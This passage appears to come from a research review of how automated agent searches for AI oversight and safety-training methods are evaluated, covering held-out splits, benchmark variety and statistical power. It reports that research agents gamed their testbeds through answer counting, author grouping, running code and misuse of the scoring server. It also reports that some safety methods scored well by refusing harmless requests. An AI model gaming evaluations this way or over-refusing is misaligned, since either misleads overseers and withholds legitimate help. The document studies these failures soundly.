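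| Mathematics | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. Four earlier methods, tuned by hand on the chat testbed, set the human baseline:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on labels the teacher was confident about;
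- having the student label the data without a teacher;
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine Claude agents needed five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, to reach 0.97.

Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. In a second run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

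The 0.97 is a search score on both chat splits combined. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 were not in the training data, but the agents used them to select methods, so they could not also serve as a final test.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the discovered methods. They differ mainly in how they decide which of the teacher's labels to trust:

| Method | How it uses the weak labels | PGR on chat |
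|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Favors labels that agree with a pattern in the student's internal activations, then adjusts the student until its verdict no longer depends on the order of the replies | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Asks the untrained student for its own verdicts, estimates where the teacher tends to be wrong, and combines the two into corrected labels | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best match the student's own way of grouping them | 0.75 |
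| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the labels the teacher is surest of, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of examples from which the student learns little | 0.62 |

All five ideas could be tried on other tasks, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold there. For example, EM posterior needs the student's verdicts to be fairly good before training.

The researchers also tracked the methods' complexity, because a method that combined twenty tricks would suggest overfitting to one dataset. Complexity rose at first and then leveled off while PGR kept climbing. This is only slightly reassuring, since a very simple method can also depend on one dataset, as the agents showed on the other two testbeds.

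### Shortcuts that also worked on the shifted splits

On mathematics and coding, agents could score well without learning anything from the teacher. The mathematics testbed contained several solutions to each problem, so agents could pick the most frequent answer. If five of eight solutions end in 204 and the other three end in different numbers, a program can mark the five as correct by counting answers alone.

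The coding shortcut, grouping solutions by the AI model that wrote them, worked despite two precautions. Wen and colleagues had taken solutions from many models so that no single model's style would bias the data, and had balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level. Some agents also wrote tests for the solutions and ran the code, which again bypassed both models.

The shortcuts based on patterns in the data also worked on the shifted splits, so someone comparing results on the two test splits could easily have mistaken these shortcuts for good oversight methods.

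For coding, the likely reason is that the same models write the solutions to harder problems, and their habits don't change. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell which of five GPT models had written a piece of JavaScript with over 95% accuracy. Accuracy was still 91% on minified code, which is compressed and lacks the usual spacing. A model that solves more easy problems correctly than other models will probably also do better on hard ones, so an agent can keep trusting the same groups.

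The mathematics split takes its problems from a different source, but their format is almost the same. AIME is an American competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed AIME in using whole-number answers for DAPO-Math-17K. If an answer was a complicated expression, they had a language model rewrite the question to ask for the sum of the numbers in it. A program can therefore easily count how many solutions agree in both datasets.

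The AIME split is also small. Each year's set has 30 problems (*Prune as You Generate*, 2026), so the two years supply only 60. If each problem contributed one solution and the student judged 75% of them correctly, chance alone would give its accuracy a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, or 0.28 PGR when the teacher and the ceiling are 20 points apart. Using several solutions per problem would reduce the noise somewhat, but the remaining noise could still hide a considerable drop.

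Even a new mathematics dataset might not have revealed the problem. Correct solutions to a mathematics question all reach the same answer, while wrong ones often reach different answers, so the most frequent answer tends to be right unless the questions are very hard or the models share a mistake. Malik and colleagues relied on this when they used majority votes to find candidate answers for the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, although they then checked every example by hand.

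The level that would expose a shortcut depends on where the shortcut comes from:

| Shortcut | Shifted split | New dataset, same task type | New task type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most common answer | Works | Probably works | Fails if there is no final answer to count |
| Group solutions by author | Works | Fails if authorship and correctness are unrelated | Fails without a similar link to authorship |
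| Run the code | Probably works | Probably works | Fails if there is no code to run |

The two entries marked "works" are results, and the others are expectations. Counting answers and running code are sensible ways to check mathematics and programs, but they don't help supervise a model on tasks with neither a final answer nor code to run. Those are the tasks for which people most need an oversight method.

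Researchers can remove a shortcut once they know about it. In the coding testbed, for example, they could include equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each author. But Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the exploits, which also included misuse of the scoring server, and agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

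### Transfer to mathematics and coding

Wen and colleagues carried two methods over from the chat testbed to mathematics and coding, which are new task types. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic. The coding result was less than half the method's score on chat but still twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics and made matters worse on coding. (A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which also changed the models, brought no significant improvement.)

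Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second method's heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, which are its answers before any training on the task. These were much weaker on coding than on mathematics. When the predictions are poor, a method that uses them to correct the teacher's mistakes can replace correct labels with wrong ones.

Research on unsupervised elicitation, which tries to get reliable labels from a model without any supervisor, has found a similar weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a deliberately impossible test in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and the elicitation method did no better than chance. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested prompting and probing methods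 on data with a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth. All of them performed worse, and combining methods only partly solved the problem. The paper warns that earlier tests may have been too optimistic because their datasets were idealized, and that failures in real use could go unnoticed because nobody would have the correct labels.

The mathematics and coding results show that a method found on chat data can work on another task type, but that success on one new task type does not guarantee success on the next. The second method succeeded on mathematics but not on coding, which a test on mathematics alone would have missed.

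Tests of two methods cannot show how often discovered methods transfer. Even if the two were a random sample, one success in two on coding would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 99%. They were not a random sample. Wen and colleagues call them representative, but Anthropic describes them as the two with the highest scores.

The results also don't show why the best method did worse on coding, because the subject, the source of the questions, the labels and the student's initial ability all changed at once. To separate these possible causes, researchers could test the method on several coding datasets, including some on which the student predicts well before training.

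The researchers also retuned the hyperparameters for mathematics and coding, so they tested whether the ideas transfer with some human help. A user without correct labels would have to keep the old settings or choose new ones using the weak labels, and might get a lower PGR. It would be useful to report results with both the settings from the search and the new settings.

Mathematics and coding may also have been less new to the search than they seem. Code makes up 22% of HelpSteer3, and mathematics and code together make up 57% of RM-Bench. If the chat testbed included these examples, the search already favored methods that could rank mathematical and programming answers. Judging a single solution is still a different task from choosing between two replies, but a subject absent from the search data would be a stricter test.

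### Holding out questions from the same benchmarks

A final test covers less when only its questions are new, as an experiment from November 2026 shows. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol repair a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that no longer refused harmful requests. The agent was searching for training data rather than an oversight method, but the evaluation followed the same logic.

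The agent had 12 hours and 338 development questions, which it could reuse freely. It wrote examples of good replies, trained a fresh version of the model on them, studied the results and tried again. Another 337 questions were held back until it had committed to one version. Both sets combined questions from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and StrongREJECT, which consists of harmful requests. GPT-6 Luna graded each reply three times.

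| Result on the held-out questions | Official Gemma | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score (out of 100) | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| Judgments of harmful help | 26 of 663 | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 |
| Judgments of refusing a harmless request | 8 of 348 | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 |

The chosen version did have one weakness on the held-out questions. It raised refusals of harmless requests by 7.2 percentage points, although Skye and Eam had ruled out any version that raised them by more than five. The 2.2-point excess could be chance, because the 348 judgments cover only 116 questions, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

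The fall in harmful help is too large to be luck. It shows that the repair works on other requests of the kind found in these two benchmarks, as judged by the same grader. If the model had learned to recognize the benchmarks' typical wording, or to write refusals that GPT-6 Luna rates highly, it would have done equally well on both sets of questions.

Chen and colleagues used StrongREJECT for a stricter test than Skye and Eam, for whom it supplied only new questions. Chen and colleagues' agents used two other benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, to work on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. StrongREJECT was therefore a new dataset in their experiment, and it also supplied a type of jailbreak that the search had not included and a different way of grading replies. Skye and Eam recommend that future tests use unseen families of scenarios, several different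 models, and human as well as AI reviewers.

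## How many settings the search itself should see

In principle, a search that scores each method in several settings should produce a winner that transfers better than a search that uses only one, because a method that suits one setting unusually well is unlikely to suit the others equally well. In the earlier example of 150 equally good methods, the winner of a search on a single setting scored 0.30 PGR too high on average. If the search averages each method's score over four unrelated settings, the effects of luck and fit to particular settings partly cancel out, and the excess falls to 0.15.

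Adding settings helps less when they are similar. Suppose again that a quarter of the variance in fit comes from the dataset and three quarters from the task type. Averaging over four datasets of the same task type leaves the task type's share unchanged, so the excess falls only to 0.25. The method that wins a search on four mathematics datasets may still suit only mathematics.

Wen and colleagues searched only on chat data, so their results cannot show whether a wider search would have found methods that transfer better. The most detailed evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of a model. These experiments have no weak teacher, so they bear on oversight methods only by analogy. The agents also train one model, which is then tested on several benchmarks. In weak-to-strong training, each setting has its own training data,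 so the agents would have to rerun the method in every setting. That would take more compute, and it would test the procedure instead of a single trained model.

### Three to five benchmarks per fault

Chen and colleagues gave the search three to five benchmarks for each of the ten faults. Any two benchmarks for the same fault had to differ in at least one of domain, data generation method, scoring, or form of interaction, such as a single question or a long conversation. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, disguise harmful requests by adding a string of characters to the end, using a role-play, or rewording the request.

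| Fault | Search benchmarks | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection, two parts of Tensor Trust | InjecAgent |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, two parts of JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench |
| Power seeking | Two measures from MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other games from MACHIAVELLI |

The number of benchmarks overstates their variety, because many are parts of the same published benchmark. All three deception benchmarks come from MASK, and the search benchmarks for six other faults come from only two published sources.

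The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

Here cᵢ is the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that the method closes on benchmark i. If any fraction is zero or negative, the whole score is zero. Three invented methods show the effect:

| Method | Gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 80%, 1% | 54% | 19% |
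| B | 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90%, 90%, −5% | 58% | 0% |

An ordinary average would pick C, although C makes the model worse on one benchmark. The geometric mean picks B.

The same thing happened in a search on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Chen and colleagues restricted this search to plain training on example replies. The best method closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.1% on another. Its overall score was below 5%, whereas the ordinary average would have been above 12%.

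For weak-to-strong training, a search could score each method by the geometric mean of its performance gap recovered (PGR) across settings. One method that Wen and colleagues tested on new task types reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. A search that scored methods this way on both tasks would have given it zero.

The geometric mean magnifies noise when one of the fractions is small. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 4% of the gap scores 19%, but if the last figure is 2%, the score drops to 15%. On a benchmark with 200 questions, that two-point difference could easily be chance.

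The problem grows with the number of settings, since a failure in any one of them reduces the score to zero. Chen and colleagues faced this when they had agents work on ten faults at once. The untrained models already did well on most of the ten, which left little room for improvement, and one unchanged fault would have made the score zero. Chen and colleagues therefore took the geometric mean over only the faults that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. Under this rule, a method that closes 20% of the gap on nine faults and leaves the tenth unchanged scores 0.9 × 20% = 18% instead of zero.

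### Searches on a single benchmark

To check whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues ran some searches on just one. For prompt injection, a team of agents worked only with Open-Prompt-Injection. The researchers then retrained the winner and tested it on the other benchmarks for this fault:

| Benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (used in the search) | 70.9% |
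| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method fitted one benchmark's surface features, but the InjecAgent result suggests that it fitted something broader. Open-Prompt-Injection and InjecAgent both hide instructions in material the model processes. Tensor Trust consists of attacks from an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password or grant them access. The method may work against the kind of injection that the first two benchmarks share.

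InjecAgent was also the held-out benchmark in the main experiment. A researcher who tested this winner on InjecAgent alone would have seen almost no loss and missed its failure on Tensor Trust.

The jailbreak experiment was larger, with three teams of eight agents each working on a different benchmark (HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT). They proposed 1,188 methods, of which 453 were trained and scored, about 150 per team. The best method from a typical agent closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three scores the team had not used. For every team, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. One score rose and the other two fell.

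One of the three scores in that average is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, according to the blog version of Chen and colleagues' study. A model that refuses more of everything would score higher on resisting jailbreaks and lower on this measure, so an average near zero could hide some improvement in resisting jailbreaks. But since two of the three scores fell, at most one of the two unfamiliar jailbreak scores can have improved.

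The main searches also tried roughly 150 methods each, and their top methods all beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Fewer attempts therefore do not explain why the single-benchmark winners did worse. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of search were not tested in the same way. It also leaves out searches on two benchmarks, so it cannot show how many benchmarks are enough. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many as possible, since it is hard to predict which single benchmark would lead to a method that transfers.

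### Shortcuts that every search setting rewards

Searching on more settings does not help if the same shortcut works in all of them. On jailbreak benchmarks, the obvious shortcut is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that refused too many harmless requests. In the StrongREJECT search, the disqualified methods closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the others. In the HarmBench search, the figures were 80% and 29%. In the most extreme case, the model answered 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

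Searching on ten faults at once did not remove the incentive to refuse, because refusing helps with many kinds of harmful request. On the model GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 out of 100, but it failed the check for refusing too many harmless requests. So did every other method that scored above 21.6, which was the best score among methods that passed.

Similarly, adding five more mathematics datasets to a search for oversight methods would probably still reward choosing the most common answer, a shortcut Wen and colleagues' agents used. Adding a single setting without final answers to count would do more to discourage it. Researchers can therefore choose search settings by asking which shortcut each one would defeat.

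Differences in answer format also matter. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) studies multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a language model take different roles and exchange messages. An automatic procedure chooses the roles and connections using examples from one domain. When one such procedure, AgentDropout, used only yes-or-no questions, the resulting system scored below 1% on legal, detective and science questions with GPT-oss-20B as the underlying model. In one case, an agent answered "True" to a multiple-choice question. Including a second answer format in the search would have exposed this kind of failure.

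### Same mechanism, different data

Whether a search on several benchmarks has succeeded depends on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues require this benchmark to share the search benchmarks' mechanism. That is fair to a method meant to fix one mechanism, since failing on a different one would not mean that the method had overfitted. But the rule also makes the test easier, and more so the more narrowly the researchers define the mechanism. For privacy, the held-out questions come from one of the search benchmarks and deal with European data protection law. The test for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success, is more demanding. The search uses questions about scoring and grading, while the held-out benchmark uses text adventures in which the model can gain rewards by acting unethically.

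For oversight methods, the nearest equivalent to a mechanism may be the reason the weak teacher makes mistakes. Some teachers make roughly random errors, while others consistently prefer, say, longer answers. A method that averages out random errors has no obvious way to correct a consistent preference. Testing it only with teachers that make random errors would be fair to its designers, but a user without correct labels may not know which kind of teacher they have. It would make sense to test the method with both kinds of teacher and report the results separately.

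### Audits as the final test

Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark to choose among each search's leading methods. This made it validation data and biased the chosen method's score upwards. If three candidates were equally good, the best of their three scores would be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, or 2.6 percentage points for a model that answers 75% of 200 questions correctly. The score of the method already at the top of each leaderboard doesn't have this bias, because that method was chosen without the held-out benchmark.

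The final test was therefore the automated audit Petri, with conversations of one, three or five turns rated from 1 to 10 (worst). The selected methods beat the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. The scenarios are new, so a method cannot do well just by fitting a benchmark's format. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so a method could do well by suiting its particular standards. In the search on ten faults at once, the agents used Petri scores to improve their methods, so Petri could not also be the final test for that search.

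For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. They ranked every method that had a positive search score and had not damaged the model's general abilities, then ran 100 three-turn audits on each of four methods:

| Method's place in the search ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
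| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Selected method, near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Higher search scores went with safer behavior up to about the middle of the ranking, with little or no gain above that. On deception, the difference between the middle and the top was well within the margin of error. The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive search score but made the model significantly worse in the audit.

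Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The search benchmarks can only bring about a certain amount of general improvement, and further gains on them mean little elsewhere.
- The models, all below or around seven billion parameters, may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them.
- Safety may improve with the logarithm of the search score, so that each further gain in the audit takes a larger gain in the search.

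Only the first explanation implies that more varied search benchmarks would help. Researchers could test it by adding benchmarks and checking whether the new winners do better in the audit. If the second is right, larger models or longer training would help instead. Methods near the top may also owe part of their lead to luck or fit, which is the selection effect. Four methods per fault are too few to decide between these explanations.

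Another experiment in the study also suggests that search scores are a poor guide to differences among the best methods. Chen and colleagues repeated two searches but allowed only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. On power seeking, the new winner matched the old one's search score and was much safer in the audit. On sycophancy, the new winner had a higher search score but did worse in the audit, barely improving on the untrained model.

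### More tasks with the same number of revisions

Goldie and colleagues varied the number of tasks directly, although they were improving an agent's prompt, not an oversight method. Each task was a complete algorithm search from DiscoGen, with its own search and held-out datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the prompt of an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 to improve results on the held-out datasets. It made thirty revisions whether it had 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks to work with.

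The researchers tested the final prompts on DiscoBench, including some areas of machine learning that the revisions had not covered. The table gives Elo ratings:

| Tasks used for revisions | Familiar areas, search datasets | Familiar areas, held-out datasets | New areas, search datasets | New areas, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
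| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1031 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1005 | 1024 |

Ratings on held-out datasets rise with every increase in the number of tasks. The agent with the 30-task prompt should beat the one with the single-task prompt in about 64% of comparisons in familiar areas and 56% in new areas, where the 95% intervals of the two ratings overlap. Part of the improvement may come from fewer failed attempts, since the share of valid solutions rose by five to seven percentage points.

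The ratings on search datasets show no such trend. A researcher judging by the ratings in familiar areas would have chosen the five-task prompt, which was 89 points worse than the 30-task prompt on held-out datasets. The wording of the prompts fits the overall pattern. Prompts found with few tasks contained advice specific to those tasks, while the 30-task prompt emphasized general principles of machine learning and discovery.

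So and colleagues' experiments show that variety does not always help. So and colleagues tested AgentDropout, which removes connections from a fully connected team of agents, and AFlow, which builds up a workflow step by step. They used examples either from one of six domains or from all six, keeping the total number the same. Averaging their results over the six test domains gives these percentages of correct answers:

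| Procedure and model | One domain, tested on the same domain | One domain, tested on the others | Mix of all six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDropout, GPT-oss-20B | 57.5 | 46.2 | 56.8 |
| AFlow, GPT-oss-20B | 52.9 | 49.1 | 55.6 |
| AgentDropout, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.3 | 36.1 | 22.0 |
| AFlow, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.9 | 51.3 | 46.1 |

With GPT-oss-20B, one system built from mixed examples did about as well as six specialized ones. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixed system did worse than even specialized systems tested outside their own domains. The mix included every test domain, so these results don't show whether a system built this way would work in a new one.

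A likely difficulty is that there were few examples in total, 60 for AgentDropout and 100 for AFlow, so an even split across six domains would leave only 10 to 17 for each. Using more examples from a single domain is not a reliable alternative. When the researchers gave AgentDropout 200 examples from one domain instead of 60, average accuracy on the other domains rose by about one point for two of the six source domains and fell for the other four.

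### A narrow search that transferred

A search on one kind of task can also find something that works on others. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a system that improves an agent's program, including its prompts, memory and planning, without retraining the underlying model. The system keeps a list of recurring problems, with the evidence for each and the results of earlier attempts to fix it. Each round, it chooses a few problems and an earlier version of the program to continue from, then changes at most three components.

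One of their tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. During the search, ADIAS worked only on tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. The final test consisted of 134 tasks from all of ALFWorld's families, including that one:

| Agent design | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ADIAS | 94.0% |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 78.4% |
| Designed by hand | 70.9% |
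| DGM-Hyperagents | 69.4% |
| Meta-Harness | 59.7% |
| SkillOpt | 0.0% |

All five automatic systems searched on the same family of tasks, but only two beat the handmade design, so the breadth of the search cannot explain the differences between them. Jiang and colleagues attribute ADIAS's success to its record of problems. When they removed the step that diagnoses failures after each round, its score fell to 63.4%.

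ADIAS also had outside information, because before the search it looked up public descriptions of the benchmark and common ways of failing at it, which could have covered the other families. Without this step, it still completed 82.8% of the tasks. The families also share many skills. To clean an object and put it away, an agent has to find the right object, carry it to the right place and recover from mistakes, as it does in other chores. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the mechanism stayed largely the same. When an oversight method moves from ranking chat replies to checking code, the two tasks may have less in common.

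### Dividing a fixed budget

A search with a fixed budget can test fewer methods if it tests each one in more settings. Chen and colleagues would have needed 30 to 50 evaluations per method to score ten faults with three to five benchmarks each, so they used a single audit of 548 conversations instead. In weak-to-strong training, each setting also requires a training run.

A simple model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a search can afford 150 training runs and tests n methods in k settings each, so that n × k = 150. The true quality of the methods varies with a standard deviation of σ_q, their fit with σ_f and the noise with σ_e. The winner's true quality then exceeds that of an average method by

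gain = E(n) × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + (σ_f² + σ_e²)/k)

where E(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, or 2.65 for 150 draws. With σ_q = 0.10 and σ_e = 0.05, the results in PGR are:

| Settings per method | Methods tested | Gain if σ_f = 0.10 | Gain if σ_f = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

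If fit varies only as much as quality, the number of settings makes little difference, except that ten are too many. If fit varies twice as much as quality, a search on five settings finds a clearly better method than a search on one, even though it tests only a fifth as many methods. Wen and colleagues' methods had uneven results on mathematics and coding, which suggests the second case, but two methods are not enough to estimate the variation.

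The model assumes that the settings are unrelated and that the search draws methods at random. Real agents learn from earlier scores, and results from several settings can show them where a method fails. A search can also save money by testing every method in one setting and only the promising ones in the rest. The first setting must then be chosen carefully, because it can eliminate a method that would have done well everywhere else.

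## How many held-out settings are needed

The number of held-out settings limits what a final test can show about settings nobody has tried. Wen and colleagues' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, so its score on a third task type is hard to predict. To quantify this uncertainty, researchers can treat the tested settings as a sample from all the settings in which people might use the method. Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*, take this approach to machine learning methods in general and compare such a study to a clinical trial. Testing a method in two settings is then like testing a drug on two patients, which is too few to show that it usually works, however carefully each is examined.

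### A model of gains across settings

In each held-out setting, researchers run the new method and a baseline, then subtract the baseline's PGR from the method's. The difference is the method's gain. In run r of setting j, it has three parts:

gain = δ + uⱼ + eⱼᵣ

- δ is the average gain over all the settings that users care about.
- uⱼ is the setting effect, which is how far the gain in setting j lies above or below the average. Its standard deviation across settings is τ.
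- eⱼᵣ is run noise from the random seed and the choice of test questions. Its standard deviation is s.

In the earlier notation, δ is the difference between the two methods' quality, and uⱼ is the difference in how well they fit setting j. If each method's fit varies with a standard deviation of 0.20 PGR, and the two methods' fits are uncorrelated, then τ = √2 × 0.20 = 0.28. With a standard deviation of 0.10, τ is 0.14. The examples below use τ = 0.25.

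Averaging n runs in one setting, each with a new seed and new questions, reduces the variance of the noise from s² to s²/n. The setting effect is the same in every run, so its variance stays at τ². Averaging over J unrelated settings then divides the total by J, which gives the standard error of the average gain:

standard error = √((τ² + s²/n) / J)

The expression under the root equals τ²/J + s²/(nJ), where nJ is the total number of runs. For a fixed number of runs, the noise term is the same however researchers distribute them. The setting term shrinks only if they add settings. With 20 runs, τ = 0.25 and s = 0.10, the options are:

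| Settings | Runs in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.178 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.082 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.060 |

Even with unlimited runs and test questions, two settings would leave a standard error of 0.177.

A new setting takes more compute than a repeat run because it needs its own weak teacher, ceiling and baseline. If setting it up takes as much compute as c runs, the best number of runs per setting is about (s/τ)√c. With c = 4 and the values above, that is 0.8, so one run per setting is still enough. Researchers should still repeat a few runs, because without repeats they cannot tell run noise from setting effects.

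Run noise can also differ greatly between settings. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) compares three language tasks on which models were trained with the same recipe but different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.002 on MNLI, 0.005 on SST-2 and 0.061 on RTE. If the teacher and the ceiling were 20 percentage points apart, the standard deviations in PGR would be 0.01, 0.03 and 0.31. Extra runs are therefore worthwhile in a setting like RTE but almost useless in one like MNLI.

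The noise is even larger when researchers evaluate a search procedure, because each new search returns a different method. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) made 1,030 runs of seven procedures that improve an AI agent's prompts, notes or code. The standard deviation of the results' true quality across runs was as high as 12.3 percentage points for some combinations of procedure, model and benchmark. In nine published papers on such procedures, the median lead over the strongest competitor was only 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size would take 5 to 23 runs of each procedure, depending on the benchmark, but almost all the published results came from a single run.

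Some published gains were much larger but depended on the evaluation setting. Zeng and colleagues found that adding a single sentence from the improved instructions to the original agent reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. More runs on the original benchmarks would have measured the gain more precisely but would not have revealed its cause.

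### From two scores to fifty settings

The usual 95% confidence interval for an average is

average ± t × (standard deviation / √J)

where t allows for the fact that researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the same few scores. For 0.94 and 0.47, the average is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.33. With only two scores, t is 12.7, and the interval is 0.71 ± 3.0. It runs from −2.3 to 3.7 and so rules out hardly any PGR that a method could plausibly have.

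The interval is so wide because two scores give little information about the spread. Their standard deviation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.15 to more than 10. With the same standard deviation, the interval would shrink to ± 0.41 for five settings and ± 0.24 for ten.

To plan a test, researchers choose the smallest average gain they want to detect, Δ, and the chance of detecting it, called the power. For 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of settings is roughly

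J = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + s²/n) / Δ²

With τ = 0.25 and negligible run noise, detecting an average gain of 0.2 takes about 13 settings, a gain of 0.1 about 49, and a gain of 0.05 almost 200. An exact calculation adds two or three settings to the figures for 0.2 and 0.1. With run noise of 0.10 and one run per setting, the number needed to detect a gain of 0.1 rises from 49 to 57. A gain of 0.2 is a realistic target, since Wen and colleagues' best method beat the human baseline on coding by slightly more than that.

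Researchers rarely use this many datasets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) stresses that the sample size in such comparisons is the number of datasets, not the number of training runs or test examples. The paper adds that this number is usually well below 30 and sometimes as low as five. Boulesteix and colleagues examined three comparisons of methods for diagnosing cancer from gene activity, which used 6, 7 and 11 datasets. They concluded that most published comparisons have too little statistical power and that five to ten datasets are generally not enough.

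In Boulesteix and colleagues' benchmark of 50 datasets, two pairs of methods had almost the same average difference in error rate, 0.038 and 0.036. The standard deviation of that difference across datasets was 0.06 for the first pair and 0.10 for the second, so the evidence for a difference was far stronger for the first (p = 0.00005 against p = 0.009). Since this spread isn't known in advance, they suggest estimating it in a small pilot study. For oversight methods, the pilot could use settings already used in the search, although the winner's gains may vary less there than elsewhere.

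Many settings are needed even when we only count how often a method beats the baseline. A method that beats it in ten settings out of ten may still fail in 26% of all settings, because a method with that failure rate has a 5% chance of ten straight successes (0.74¹⁰ = 0.05). By the same standard, ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 straight successes, and ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59.

Comparing two methods' failure rates takes even more settings than putting an upper limit on one method's rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests, in which evaluators count a model's harmful replies. After 400 prompts without a harmful reply, evaluators can conclude that a model's rate is below 0.75%. But if a model's rate is 1%, they need about 3,700 prompts per model to show that another model halves it. Similarly, researchers can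 conclude that an oversight method fails in fewer than 10% of settings if it succeeds in 29 out of 29. To show that one method fails in 10% of settings and another in 20%, they would need about 157 settings for each, if they tested the two on separate settings.

### The log-confidence loss on 21 datasets

EleutherAI's 2024 experiments include a test of this kind on an oversight method. The method, the log-confidence loss, encourages the student to trust its own judgment when it disagrees with the teacher. During training, it replaces each of the teacher's labels with a mixture:

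new label = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's current verdict

EleutherAI set α to 0.5. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student's current prediction is "yes", which counts as 1, the new label is 0.7.

The comparison with ordinary training covered 25 datasets, but on four of them every model was already almost perfect. On the other 21, the log-confidence loss did better 16 times. Whether that counts as evidence of a real improvement depends on the statistical test. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the new loss made no difference:

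| Test | What it takes into account | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The size of every difference | 0.135 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Which differences are larger than which | 0.079 |
| Sign test | Only the number of wins | 0.013 |

EleutherAI reported the first two and called the evidence weak. The sign test result follows from the 16 wins, since a fair coin has a 0.013 probability of landing heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses.

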